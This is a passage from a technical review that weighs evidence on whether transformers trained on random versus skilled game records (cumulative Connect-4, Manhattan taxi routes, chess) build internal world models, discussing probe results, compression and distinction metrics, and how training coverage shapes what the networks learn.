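Vafa and colleagues criticise top-1 legality using *cumulative Connect-4*, a game without an end rule. The board has seven columns and $n$ rows, and play continues until it is full. They define the state as the number of discs in each column, so it doesn't include colours.

Their example predictor gives every column probability 1/7 after every history. It knows nothing about the board, but its predictions are exactly right for random play whenever no column is full. The share of height combinations with no full column is

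$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7,$$

which is 99.3 per cent when $n = 1{,}000$. Vafa and colleagues accordingly write that this predictor gives a valid next move in more than 99 per cent of states. On a board with six rows, the share with no full column is only 34 per cent.

Random games reach some height combinations more often than others. On the thousand-row board, every column is open on roughly 96 per cent of the turns in a complete random game. The predictor loses only about 0.03 bits per move compared with an exact one. So exact prediction of random play can require a large amount of state, even though learning that state would improve a network's predictions very little.

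Tests that look further ahead expose the problem. Vafa and colleagues show two positions with the same legal moves. Some continuation of four moves is legal from one position but not the other, yet about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both. The predictor that ignores the board has zero recall on their distinction metric for every pair of different states.

A perfect predictor of skilled play would instead score badly on the compression metric. The histories 2 5 3 3 4 4 and 5 2 3 3 4 4 lead to the same state in cumulative Connect-4, because the column heights match. But the predictor gives most of its probability to column 1 after one history and column 6 after the other. With an acceptance threshold of 1 per cent, it rejects the other columns, which each have a probability of about a third of a per cent. The metric would count this as a failure to treat the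 two histories as the same state, although the predictor is correctly using the disc colours, which the definition of the state leaves out.

### Legality and choice

Random play depends only on which moves are legal, while skilled play can also depend on other features of the board. Suppose two states have the same legal continuations, but a player with a full-support policy chooses moves with different probabilities in those states, or after some sequence of moves that is legal from both. A model must distinguish the two states to predict this player exactly, but it doesn't need to distinguish them to predict random play exactly. In this case, the earlier result on full-support policies gives a strict increase in the world state that prediction requires.

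Skill alone does not make the disc colours necessary for predicting a player's moves in Connect-4. The column heights are enough to predict a player whose goal is to fill the left-hand columns first, however well they play. But predicting a player who chooses columns by the colours of the top discs requires those colours, even if this is a terrible way to play. In Othello, legality already depends on colours, so the player's choices add less to what a predictor must track.

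The games must also vary enough that predicting them requires the board. Böck confirms that the first player can force a win on the 41st move by starting in the centre. If two perfect players always broke ties in the same way, every game would be the same 41 moves, and the number of moves played would be enough to predict the next one. A policy that leaves out many legal moves can therefore use the whole board to choose its moves, yet produce games that can be predicted with almost no knowledge of the board. Occasional mistakes or varied openings would make the disc colours necessary again.

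### Experiments on trained networks

No published experiment appears to compare networks trained on random and skilled records of a game like full-board Connect-4. A few studies come close.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small language models on tic-tac-toe, with one objective that rewarded any legal move and another that rewarded the best move. The models had already learned from ordinary text, and they were not trained to predict game records. The prompts covered all 5,478 boards that can arise when play stops at three in a row. Each prompt showed the current board, so a model could read who held each square without working it out from the moves.

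Nagar and Tan found that training changed which information dominated the models' activations but made no new information available. Probes identified whose turn it was perfectly both before and after training, and they were no better after training at reading strategic features such as the need to block. This is useful evidence about how a model uses a board it can see, but weak evidence about whether predicting skilled moves makes a network reconstruct a board it can't see. The Connect-4 experiment in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* has the same limitation, because its model chooses moves from pictures of the board.

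In *Transformers Learn Transition Dynamics when Trained to Predict Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) did not show their networks the board. They trained eight-layer transformers on a million Connect-4 games from each of two kinds of skilled program. One program had learned to estimate the value of each move, and the other used tree search with 100 trial playouts per decision. Some networks received the list of columns played, while others received the coordinates where the discs landed. The researchers then used probes to try to recover the program's estimated values for all seven columns.

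For tree-search games recorded as columns, the mean squared error of a nonlinear probe fell from 0.0416 at the first layer to 0.0195 at the eighth. Good estimates of a move's value depend on disc colours, so the improvement suggests that the network computed something about those colours. But the program gave full columns a value of zero, so part of the improvement could come from learning column heights.

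Chen and colleagues' test of whether a probe picks the best move is less convincing. At the first layer, the error rate is 3.46 per cent for both linear and nonlinear probes and for both kinds of tree-search record. One would expect such exact agreement if the probes had all learned to name the same column every time. Deeper layers do no better. The baseline also gives the probe random numbers instead of an untrained network's activations, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from training. They didn't probe for disc colours or train on random games.

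A direct test would train identical networks on equal numbers of random and skilled full-board Connect-4 games, with both sets starting from the same varied openings. Probes would then measure how accurately each network represents column heights and disc colours. In the random games, colours would never help predict any move, so the pre-caching and circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues found in Othello would not lead the network to compute them. The test would also need an untrained network as a baseline, because a disc's colour depends only on whether it was played on an odd or even turn, and a probe might be able to work that out from the raw record of moves.

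## Manhattan taxi routes: random walks against shortest paths

Vafa and colleagues compare random and purposeful taxi routes through Manhattan, where the hidden state is the taxi's location. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting a two-way block as two streets. Each street has one of eight compass labels, no intersection has two exits with the same label, and a typical intersection has only two exits. Each route's record lists the origin, the destination, the direction of each move and an end symbol, in that order. It never lists the current intersection, so a predictor has to work it out by following the moves from the origin. Pairing every current intersection with every destination gives about 21 million states.

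The researchers generated three kinds of ride:

- For *shortest paths*, they took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and computed the shortest route between them.
- For *noisy shortest paths*, they lengthened every street by a random amount, as traffic might, and computed the routes again. They did this with 50 different sets of street lengths.
- For *random walks*, they picked a starting intersection uniformly at random and a length between 3 and 100, then took a random street at each intersection. Wherever the walk stopped became the destination in the record.

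### What a predictor needs for each kind of ride

If a shortest-path algorithm returns one route for each pair of endpoints, the origin, the destination and the number of moves so far determine the next move. The best predictor therefore has zero loss and doesn't need to track the current intersection separately. It also doesn't need to distinguish all the intersections. For example, two taxis on different avenues, each three blocks south of its destination, may both go north three times and stop. They are then in the same predictive state, even if the side streets around them differ.

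But Vafa and colleagues tested the networks on pairs of endpoints that were not in the training data, so the networks had to work out the routes. Finding the shortest route exactly requires the lengths of streets across much of the map, far more information than the exits from one corner. An approximate answer may require much less, since heading towards the destination is often right on a grid.

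To predict a random walk, a network needs information about which streets are open at the current corner. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, count 104 sets of exits in Manhattan. If every exit were equally likely, predicting the next move exactly would require only distinguishing these 104 sets and recognising the destination.

But the exits are not equally likely, because the record gives the destination in advance. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) works out the effect for walkers on a square grid who must reach a given point after a fixed number of steps, with every complete route equally likely. Suppose a walker is two steps east of the target with four steps left. Sixteen routes end at the target. Nine begin with a step west, three north, three south and one east. The walker therefore goes west with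 probability 9/16, although all four moves are legal. With 40 steps left, each probability is within three percentage points of 1/4.

Sampling complete games uniformly would have had the same effect in Othello. The taxi walks are a little more complicated, because the predictor doesn't know how long the walk will be and corners differ in their number of exits, but the destination still affects the next-move probabilities. These can differ even between two corners with the same exits. So the taxi walks are not quite random legal play, and predicting the next move exactly requires knowing more about the state than which moves are legal.

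### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar histories

All three networks do well on the older tests. They nearly always rank a legal move first, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes between new pairs of endpoints were the true shortest path.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top move is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
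| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first two tests use held-out rides of the kind each network trained on. The other three use randomly generated histories, which resemble the random-walk network's training data, but the other two networks trained only on direct routes. Vafa and colleagues write that they sample only histories in which the model gives every move a probability above 1 per cent. That would reduce the mismatch, but their detailed description of the sampling does not include this step.

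As with expert Othello, the low recall scores reveal little about what the route-finding networks have learned, because even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would have a recall close to zero. Compression largely avoids this problem, so the shortest-path network's score of 0.10 is a real failure. But the failure is on unfamiliar histories, so it is mainly evidence about coverage.

Beckmann and colleagues compared the activations inside the three networks. They averaged the activations for each intersection and checked how often a new activation was closest to the correct intersection's average. They also trained probes to identify the intersection that each legal move would lead to. They then looked for a "goal compass", a part of the activations that encodes the direction of the destination. To test whether the network used it, they set the compass to a chosen direction and measured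 how closely the taxi followed it.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error in following the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The 12.7 per cent is a share of intersections, whereas the probe accuracy of 0.91 is a share of examples, in which busy intersections count for more. The two studies also read the activations differently, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

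The route-finding networks represent the direction of the destination well but the current corner only roughly. This is what we would expect if direction were enough to predict most of a direct route, and it is the best evidence in the taxi case that predicting shortest paths requires less world state. It isn't conclusive, because real taxi rides pass through some corners much more often than others, and a network may represent the quiet ones badly because they were rare in its training data.

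### One detour is usually enough

The table gives the share of rides that stayed valid when the experimenters replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones.

| Moves replaced | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

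The second row is worse than it looks, because most of the rides had no detour. A held-out shortest-path ride has about 39 moves, so when the experimenters replace 1 per cent of moves, about 68 per cent of rides have no detour ($0.99^{39} \approx 0.68$). The network completed 69 per cent, so almost every ride with even one detour failed. The noisy routes have about 52 moves, so about 59 per cent have no detour, and the score was 52 per cent. Each score has a standard error of about five points.

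A network that predicted from only the origin, the destination and the step count would fail this way, because after a detour it would continue with the original directions from the wrong corner. The failure may therefore reflect how little world state is needed to predict shortest paths. But the shortest-path rides in the training data contain no detours, so poor coverage could also explain the failure.

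Changing the training data would not easily separate the two explanations, because better coverage would also raise the state demand. Suppose each ride began with a few random turns and then took the shortest route from wherever the taxi had ended up. The training data would then include recoveries from detours, but the origin, destination and step count would no longer determine the next move, so the network would also need to track the taxi's current corner.

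The route-finding networks did about equally badly under adversarial detours. The random-walk network still completed 93 per cent of rides with half its moves replaced, but only 51 per cent with three-quarters replaced.

### Ten times the data for almost no gain

As in Othello, the training sets differ in size as well as in kind, and so do the networks.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
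|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data | Until the network overfitted | 5 | 1 |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

The noisy-path network had ten times as many sequences as the shortest-path network and 17 times as many parameters. Its probe accuracy was only 0.01 higher and its recall 0.04 higher, and its compression was 0.05 lower. Over five passes it processed about 8.4 billion tokens, more than the random-walk network did. Another threefold increase in distinct sequences is therefore very unlikely to explain by itself why recall rises from 0.24 to 1.00 with random walks.

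Network size doesn't explain the difference either. Beckmann and colleagues tested a small random-walk network with 48 layers of width 384 and about as many parameters as the shortest-path network. By their measure, 99.7 per cent of intersections were identifiable in its activations.

The noisy routes may have increased the amount of data without adding much coverage. Vafa and colleagues lengthened a street of length $W$ by a random amount with mean $W$ and variance $W$. If the lengths are in metres, a 100-metre block becomes about 200 metres, give or take 10. This mostly changes which of several almost equally short routes is the shortest. The taxis still travel between the same places, and they never wander away from the destination or circle a block. Random walks start at every intersection equally often, and they do wander away from the destination and circle blocks.

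The comparison therefore leaves coverage and state demand as the main explanations, and probably both contribute. Drawing the endpoints of the shortest paths uniformly from the map would give less-travelled areas a more even share of the data without changing what the predictor needs to know. Training on 2.9 million random walks would show how much the volume of data contributes, but Vafa and colleagues report neither experiment.

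Deterministic moves may also be harder to learn from, even when predicting them requires little state. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a random walk around a circle to the best possible accuracy, but that training fails when the walker always goes the same way. Training results can therefore be a poor guide to how much state a task demands. This difficulty probably doesn't explain the taxi results, since the shortest-path network did learn its deterministic routes.

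### A good map and a lost taxi

The random-walk network passes nearly every distinction test but only half of the compression tests. It also seems to have an impossible map of Manhattan. To draw the map, Vafa and colleagues had the network generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. They kept the intersections in their true places and added the true street for each legal move. For each illegal move, they invented a street to the nearby intersection from which the rest of the ride could continue longest. The resulting map had some streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers.

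They also considered whether the network had the right map but made occasional errors. As a control, they took a set of correct rides and changed the label of one move in 20 per cent of them, to match the share of the network's rides that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these rides was much closer to the real one than the network's map was, so they concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

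Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network and disagree. They argue that it has a good map but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position. They identified the intersections in the network's activations and tested whether the network uses them. With the taxi one move from its destination, they edited the activations to represent a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. For 94.0 per cent of the 4,202 intersections they could test, the network's move was correct for the edited position in more than half of the trials. When they inserted an intersection into the activations and then supplied a legal move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 per cent of streets.

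The network can confuse intersections because the activation directions that represent them overlap. Each activation vector has 1,600 numbers, but the directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens and interference from the others grows. The network may then choose an exit that exists at another intersection but not at the true one. Many of these confusions cause no immediate error, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions. Othello networks likewise tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

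Such rides were almost absent from training. The random pairs in the map test are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training rides. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary positions and 5.4 per cent of those in the map test. Yet 57.4 per cent of the rides that fail with an illegal move fail at such positions. The impossible map therefore results largely from gaps in training coverage, even though this network trained on random walks.

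This account may also explain the control. Changing one label leaves the rest of the ride consistent with the true route, whereas a network that has lost track of its position may continue along streets from another part of town. Accounting for a few hundred such rides could require many strange streets. Beckmann and colleagues found an illegal move in only 8.5 per cent of the rides. Most of the other failed rides probably never reached their destination.

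The compression failures have a similar cause. When two routes lead to the same intersection, the random-walk network represents that intersection correctly but makes mistakes later in the ride. It scores 100 per cent when the continuations are one move long, and its score falls to 50 per cent only with full-length continuations. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair they found the correct shared intersection in the activations after both histories. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the histories, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

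They then strengthened the signal for the correct corner after every move, which raised the share of legal rides in the map test from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. The low compression score is therefore only partly due to the model losing its place. The acceptance threshold also contributes. In a smaller run by Vafa and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79 and left recall at 0.97.

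### Training a network to predict its own next state

The random-walk data also test whether a different training objective helps. In next-latent prediction, Teoh and colleagues add a small second network during training that predicts the transformer's next activation vector from the current one and the next move. The transformer's weights adjust to make this prediction easier, which pushes the transformer towards the belief-state condition that ordinary next-move training leaves out.

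They compared it with ordinary next-move training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several future moves at once. All the networks trained on random walks.

| Measure | Next move only | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid rides between new endpoints | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Compression | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Valid rides with 75% random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
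| Effective dimensions of the activations | 160 | 58 | 53 |

The gain in compression is modest, and multi-token prediction does just as well on detours. Even the plain network beats the scores Vafa and colleagues reported, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes instead of one and used endpoints no more than 50 moves apart.

When Beckmann and colleagues ran their own tests on small networks of this kind, the difference in behaviour nearly disappeared. Compression was 0.523 with ordinary training and 0.556 with next-latent prediction, and success under adversarial detours was 77.5 and 78.5 per cent respectively. The street probe improved most clearly, finding the correct next intersection 94.8 per cent of the time, up from 81.9.

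These results concern the gap between the information that prediction requires and the information that a network gathers into one vector. They are not evidence about coverage or state demand, because the rides are the same for every objective.

### Random and expert data in Four Rooms and Push-T

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, compared random and near-expert data on a different task, predicting the next picture of the world from earlier pictures and an action. In Four Rooms, a small grid maze, the picture shows the entire state, so differences between datasets there reflect their coverage, not how much state the prediction requires.

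Random actions gave the best results in Four Rooms when each run began at a random position, but did much worse when every run began at the same place. Most of the benefit therefore came from the random starting positions rather than the random moves.

Expert data could also work, given enough of it. A network trained on 150 expert runs ignored the action it received and predicted whatever the expert usually did in that position. With 300,000 runs from the same source, it responded almost perfectly to every action. The experts were trained programs whose choices were still slightly random, so their rare moves eventually showed the effects of all the actions. Records from any full-support policy should likewise reveal the same rules as random play, but much more slowly.

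Bateman and colleagues use the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state, to measure how much a dataset reveals. In a deterministic world where each action leads to a different state, this equals the entropy of the player's choice. In the middle of the five-position walk, for example, the random walker provides 1.58 bits per move, the skilled walker provides 0.16, and a player who always makes the same move there provides none.

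They prove that this quantity limits how much the action can improve a model's predictions, averaged over the same states and choices. The limit doesn't apply to a test with a different mix of actions. For example, the network trained on 300,000 expert runs learned to predict actions that the experts seldom took.

Random data were less effective in Push-T, where a simulated robot arm pushes a T-shaped block towards a target. The researchers started with about 3,000 expert runs and added 500 more from various sources. Adding random runs brought no lasting improvement in predicting the arm's position. The researchers' own method seeks out actions whose effects are unclear from the existing data. Adding 500 of its runs matched the result of 300,000 expert runs on one of the two main tests. They trained only one network per dataset, so small differences between sources mean little.

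Their explanation is again coverage. Random actions can reach every part of a small maze, but a robot arm that moves at random from a limited set of starting positions misses most of what it could do with the block. The taxi walks had the same advantage as the successful runs in Four Rooms, because they began at every intersection equally often. On a square grid, a hundred random moves typically end about ten blocks from the start. If all 91 million walks had begun at one corner, most of Manhattan would rarely have appeared in them.

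## Chess: random, human and engine games

In the Othello and taxi experiments, the random training sets were far larger than the skilled ones. Skilled chess games are plentiful, so researchers can compare training sets of similar size. When they do, networks trained on human games follow the rules better, by the most obvious measure, than networks trained on random games.

### What decides whether a chess move is legal

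A move's legality depends on where the pieces stand, including distant ones, because no player may leave their own king under attack. Suppose Black has a king on e8 and a knight on e5, White has a rook on e1, and the rest of the e-file is empty. The knight is pinned, meaning that it shields the king from the rook, so it has no legal moves. If the rook were on d1 instead, the knight could move. A player whose king is already in check may only make moves that end the check.

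Whether a move is legal can also depend on earlier moves. Castling, in which the king and a rook move together, is allowed only if neither has moved before. A pawn that has just advanced two squares can be captured *en passant*, as if it had advanced one, but only on the next move.

Suppose both players bring out their kingside knights. In a longer version of the game, White then moves the rook from h1 to g1 and back, while Black moves the knight back to g8 and out again. Both games reach the same board with the same legal moves, because White's bishop still blocks castling. Once the bishop moves away, White can castle in the short game but not in the long one, where the rook has already moved. The two histories are therefore in the same class of the next-move partition but in different continuation classes.

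Neither the number of moves played nor a repeated position affects which moves are legal, but repetition or a long run without captures or pawn moves can end the game in a draw. Predicting the end symbol may therefore require some facts about the game's history. Almost any piece can affect legal moves sooner or later, so an exact predictor of random play needs nearly the whole board. Unlike in Connect-4, predicting skilled play requires little additional information about the board.

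### Opponents that look for illegal replies

For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity trained transformers with 86 million weights on six sets of games. Three contain random games. The other three are 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each move is written as its starting and destination squares, such as e2e4, and the network predicts the two squares one after the other. Below, a "move" means one player's move.

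In the test, a network played Black and always chose its top prediction. Each of 1,000 games began with a different ten-move opening from the network's training set. White always played legally. The network failed if it played an illegal move or predicted the end of a game that wasn't over.

White's moves came from several kinds of opponent. The simplest opponent moves at random. The strongest looks one move ahead and picks the move after which the network gives some illegal reply the highest probability. Another plays the legal move the network ranks lowest, as in the adversarial detours of Vafa and colleagues. It did about as well as the random opponent.

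The table gives the results for ordinary next-token training against the random opponent. The first column of figures comes from held-out games of the kind each network trained on. The lengths exclude the opening.

| Training games | Illegal top move, held-out games | All failures | Illegal replies | False endings | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 3.66% | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79 moves |
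| 500,000 strong human | 3.60% | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65 moves |
| 10 million random | 0.14% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 107 moves |
| 8 million engine | 0.23% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 52 moves |
| 16 million Lichess | 0.15% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50 moves |

The total for the 10 million random games is more than six times the total for Lichess. Data volume can't explain much of this gap, because the two sets contain 0.97 billion and 1.14 billion moves. The networks trained on 500,000 games differ in the same direction, even though the random games at that size contain more moves than the human games. If random play forces a network to learn every legal move, the random-game networks should have been the hardest to trick into a mistake.

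### Long games and false endings

Much of the contradiction comes from how the test counts failures. Among the networks trained on 500,000 games, the one trained on human games makes illegal replies more often, but the one trained on random games has more failures in total, mainly because of false endings.

For the larger networks, the length of the games matters too. The Lichess network's games are less than half as long as those of the network trained on 10 million random games, presumably because it often checkmates an opponent who moves at random. It therefore has fewer chances to make a mistake. The network makes half the moves, so dividing its illegal replies by the number of replies gives

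$$\frac{0.049}{50.4/2} \approx 0.19\%$$

for Lichess and about 0.17 per cent for the 10 million random games. These are nearly equal, and close to the error rates on held-out games. The engine-game network's rate is 0.47 per cent. Among the networks trained on 500,000 games, the rates are 1.5 per cent for random play and 2.2 per cent for human play.

Illegal replies and false endings should account for all the failures, but for the 10 million random games they make up only 26 of the 67 percentage points. The rest probably happened after move 150, where the longest training games stop and many networks suddenly become unreliable. The missing share is also largest where games last longest, and is under two points for the engine-game network, whose games average 52 moves.

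The same limit makes the random games less random than they look. In *Chess-World-Model*, 10,000 games of uniformly random moves average 328 moves each, so a 150-move limit probably discards most random games. The games that survive average 97 moves. If $n(h)$ is the number of legal moves after history $h$, and $E(h)$ is the probability that random play from there ends by move 150, then the probability of a move in the surviving games is

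$$P(m \mid h) = \frac{1}{n(h)} \cdot \frac{E(hm)}{E(h)}.$$

A predictor near the limit must therefore determine which moves still allow the game to end in time, which is harder than listing the legal moves. Knowing the destination in advance affects the taxi walks in a similar way.

False endings may have a simpler cause. If ten pieces can move and random play makes each about equally likely, no starting square gets much more than 10 per cent. An end symbol with 15 per cent then ranks first, even though the network gives an 85 per cent probability to the game continuing. A network trained on human games often gives one starting square a much higher probability, so that square ranks above the end symbol.

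Networks trained on random games are better at recognising real endings. In a test on 10,000 games that end in checkmate and 1,000 that end in stalemate, the network trained on 10 million random games predicted the end after the last move, and nowhere earlier, in 68 per cent of games. The Lichess network did so in 31 per cent and the engine-game network in 25 per cent. Resignations explain part of the Lichess figure, since 70 per cent of Lichess games stop before the rules end them. But the engine-game network scored even lower, although all engine games end by the rules. Recognising checkmate means knowing that *no* move is legal, so this result is some of the best evidence in chess for the common argument. The evidence is weaker because Balogh and Jelasity do not report whether the test games were random or skilled.

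### One legal favourite is enough

Top-1 legality is an easier test for a network that gives one move a high probability. Suppose 30 legal moves share 96 per cent of the probability equally, so each gets 3.2 per cent. If one illegal move gets the other 4 per cent, it ranks first and the network fails. A network that gives 60 per cent to one legal move would pass even if the other 40 per cent all went to illegal moves.

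The chess network trained on 10 million random games is much less certain about the next move than the Lichess network. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same prediction loss. Per square, it is 5.76 for the random-game network and 2.16 for the Lichess network. A move consists of two squares, so the random-game network's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 33 equally likely moves, compared with fewer than five for the Lichess network.

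Sampling from a network's four most probable tokens, instead of always taking the top one, also tests its lower-ranked predictions. Against the random opponent, this raises the Lichess network's failure rate from 10.7 to 24.6 per cent, but raises that of the network trained on 10 million random games only from 67.3 to 70.3 per cent. The gap between the networks trained on 500,000 games almost disappears, with failure rates of 96.3 per cent for random training and 95.4 per cent for human training. Some of the increase could come from weaker play, which makes games longer. Still, much of the human-game network's apparent advantage in the matched comparison depends on always taking its top token.

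An older experiment tested moves that players didn't choose. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on 200,000 high-quality human games, using the same notation. They gave it a game's moves so far, followed by the starting square of a piece, and checked whether it predicted a legal destination. Its top prediction was legal 97.7 per cent of the time for the piece the player moved next, but 91.9 per cent of the time for any piece that had a legal move.

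Toshniwal and colleagues also took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal destinations, about five on average. Only 85.6 per cent of these were legal for the piece the player moved. They consider this unsurprising in a network trained only on meaningful moves. But if players occasionally choose each legal move, the illegal predictions are still errors, because a perfect predictor would rank even the rarest legal move above an illegal one.

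Predicting skilled play evidently doesn't stop a network from tracking the pieces, so the network's trouble with legal moves doesn't mean that it had lost track of them. In another version of the experiment, a random 15 per cent of the moves in the training games carried a label for the type of piece. The researchers could then prompt the network with the letter N and see which square it predicted for a knight. It predicted a square with a movable piece of the right type 100 per cent of the time for the type that moved next, and 99.6 per cent for types chosen without regard to the next move. The labels gave it extra help, but the test positions were 51 to 100 moves into unseen human games.

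### After sixty random moves

Balogh and Jelasity offer a related explanation for the Lichess network's low failure rate. They argue that because the network predicts good moves, play keeps returning to positions like those in its training data. To test this, they replaced the familiar ten-move openings with random legal openings of 20, 40 or 60 moves.

| Opening | Failures, random opponent | Failures, look-ahead opponent |
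|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from the training games | 11% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The rise in failures supports their explanation. The random opponent moves the same way as before, so the extra failures come from the network's starting position. They conclude that the network "does not capture the true abstract transition rules", and it certainly doesn't apply those rules reliably in every position.

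However, the test doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from the effect of starting later in the game. A game that begins at move 60 skips the opening, where networks make few mistakes. Using the first 60 moves of real Lichess games as openings would have provided a control.

Balogh and Jelasity ran the test with 60 random opening moves only on two Lichess networks, the ordinary one and one that also learned to report the board. They didn't run it on any network trained on random games. In the ordinary test, those networks already start from random openings because their training games are random, but the openings are only ten moves long. The network trained on 10 million random games fails in 67 per cent of games against the random opponent and 97 per cent against the look-ahead opponent. Both rates are higher than the Lichess network's after 60 random moves. But about 42 of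 the 67 percentage points are probably failures after move 150, and about half the games against the look-ahead opponent end with a false ending. Without the same breakdown for the Lichess network, the figures don't show which network applies the rules better in random positions.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026, *chess-models*) released all 48 networks from the project, so other researchers could settle this without new training. They would need to start both networks from the same random openings, stop at move 150, and count illegal moves per reply.

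Balogh and Jelasity also compared the moves to which each network gave at least 1 per cent probability with the full set of legal moves. Networks trained on random games matched that set better. But even a perfect predictor of human play would leave out many legal moves at this threshold, so the comparison has the same bias as the distinction scores in Othello.

### Training on all the legal moves at once

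A better comparison uses the same kind of target for every training set. Balogh and Jelasity did this by training networks on all the legal moves instead of the move played. Their target divides the probability equally among the pieces that can move, then equally among each piece's moves. For example, after White and Black both advance their king's pawns two squares, White's king has one legal move and the bishop beside it has five, so the king's move gets five times the probability of each bishop move.

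The breakdown for the 10 million random games explains how this target can make a network more robust and still raise its total failures.

| Against the random opponent | Next-token target | All-legal-moves target |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 67.3% | 87.4% |
| Illegal replies | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| False endings | 16.4% | 5.6% |
| Failures not in either category | 41.6% | 75.6% |
| Average length after the opening | 107 moves | 131 moves |

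For lengths seen in training, the new target reduces the combined rate of illegal replies and false endings from about 0.48 to 0.18 per cent of replies. But more games reach move 150, so more fail afterwards, which raises the total.

The benefit depends on the amount of data. With 2 million random games, the share of replies that are illegal barely changes, and the improvement comes from fewer false endings. With 500,000 games, illegal replies become more common, but the drop in false endings offsets the increase, and the overall error rate stays at about 2 per cent.

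Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse after move 150 as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board representation that works at any game length. The collapse may also occur because the networks give each place in the sequence its own learned vector, and training never adjusted the vectors for later places. A second set of networks, built on the LLaMA design, encodes relative distances instead. Some of these networks predict legal moves past move 150, especially with the all-legal-moves target. They still show a strong bias towards the training length, so learned position vectors don't fully explain the collapse.

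For human games, training with the all-legal-moves target no longer rewards good play. The Lichess network's total rises from 10.7 to 91.4 per cent, but its average game also lengthens from 50 to 132 moves. The rate of illegal moves per reply rises only from 0.19 to 0.23 per cent. A network trained this way seldom beats a random opponent, so its games reach the unfamiliar positions beyond move 150.

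Changing the training positions while keeping the target fixed has a larger effect. Among the networks trained on 500,000 games, illegal replies end 76 per cent of games when the training positions are random and 99 per cent when they come from human play. The share of individual replies that are illegal is about 1.9 per cent for random positions and 4.0 per cent for human ones. With larger training sets, that share is 0.09 per cent for 10 million random games and 0.23 per cent for 16 million Lichess games.

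Both networks in each pair had to learn the same function of the board, so the gap can't come from a difference in what the targets require. Random games probably covered the test positions better, because a random opponent creates positions that resemble those in random games more than those in human games. This is the clearest result in favour of random data in the chess experiments, but it concerns the range of positions rather than how much state a network needs to predict the players' moves.

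### A correct board and an illegal move

By contrast, linear probes of the ordinary next-token networks were more accurate after training on human games than on random ones. Balogh and Jelasity measured how often a probe on the last layer correctly identified a square's contents, counting only squares that held a piece or that the probe labelled as occupied. With 500,000 training games, accuracy was 60 per cent for random games and 75 per cent for human games. With the largest set of each kind, it was 88 and 92 per cent.

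These results don't show that human games teach a better representation of the board. Random games last longer and scatter the pieces more widely, and the probes lose accuracy as games go on. Balogh and Jelasity also give no results for untrained networks, which would show how much easier human positions are to guess.

They then trained some networks to both predict moves and report the board. The reported boards became almost perfect for the largest datasets, but the random opponent's success rate hardly changed, going from 67 to 70 per cent for the 10 million random games and from 11 to 8 per cent for Lichess. An opponent designed to make the reported board wrong was also weak. When it did force an illegal reply, that reply was usually illegal on the reported board too.

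A network's last layer can contain an accurate board even when the network outputs an illegal move, as happened in checkers. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes recover have little causal role in most of the networks they tested. This conclusion is reasonable for the last layer, where a network has nearly finished computing its move, but the evidence for it is weaker in the middle layers, where edits to the stored board changed an Othello network's moves.

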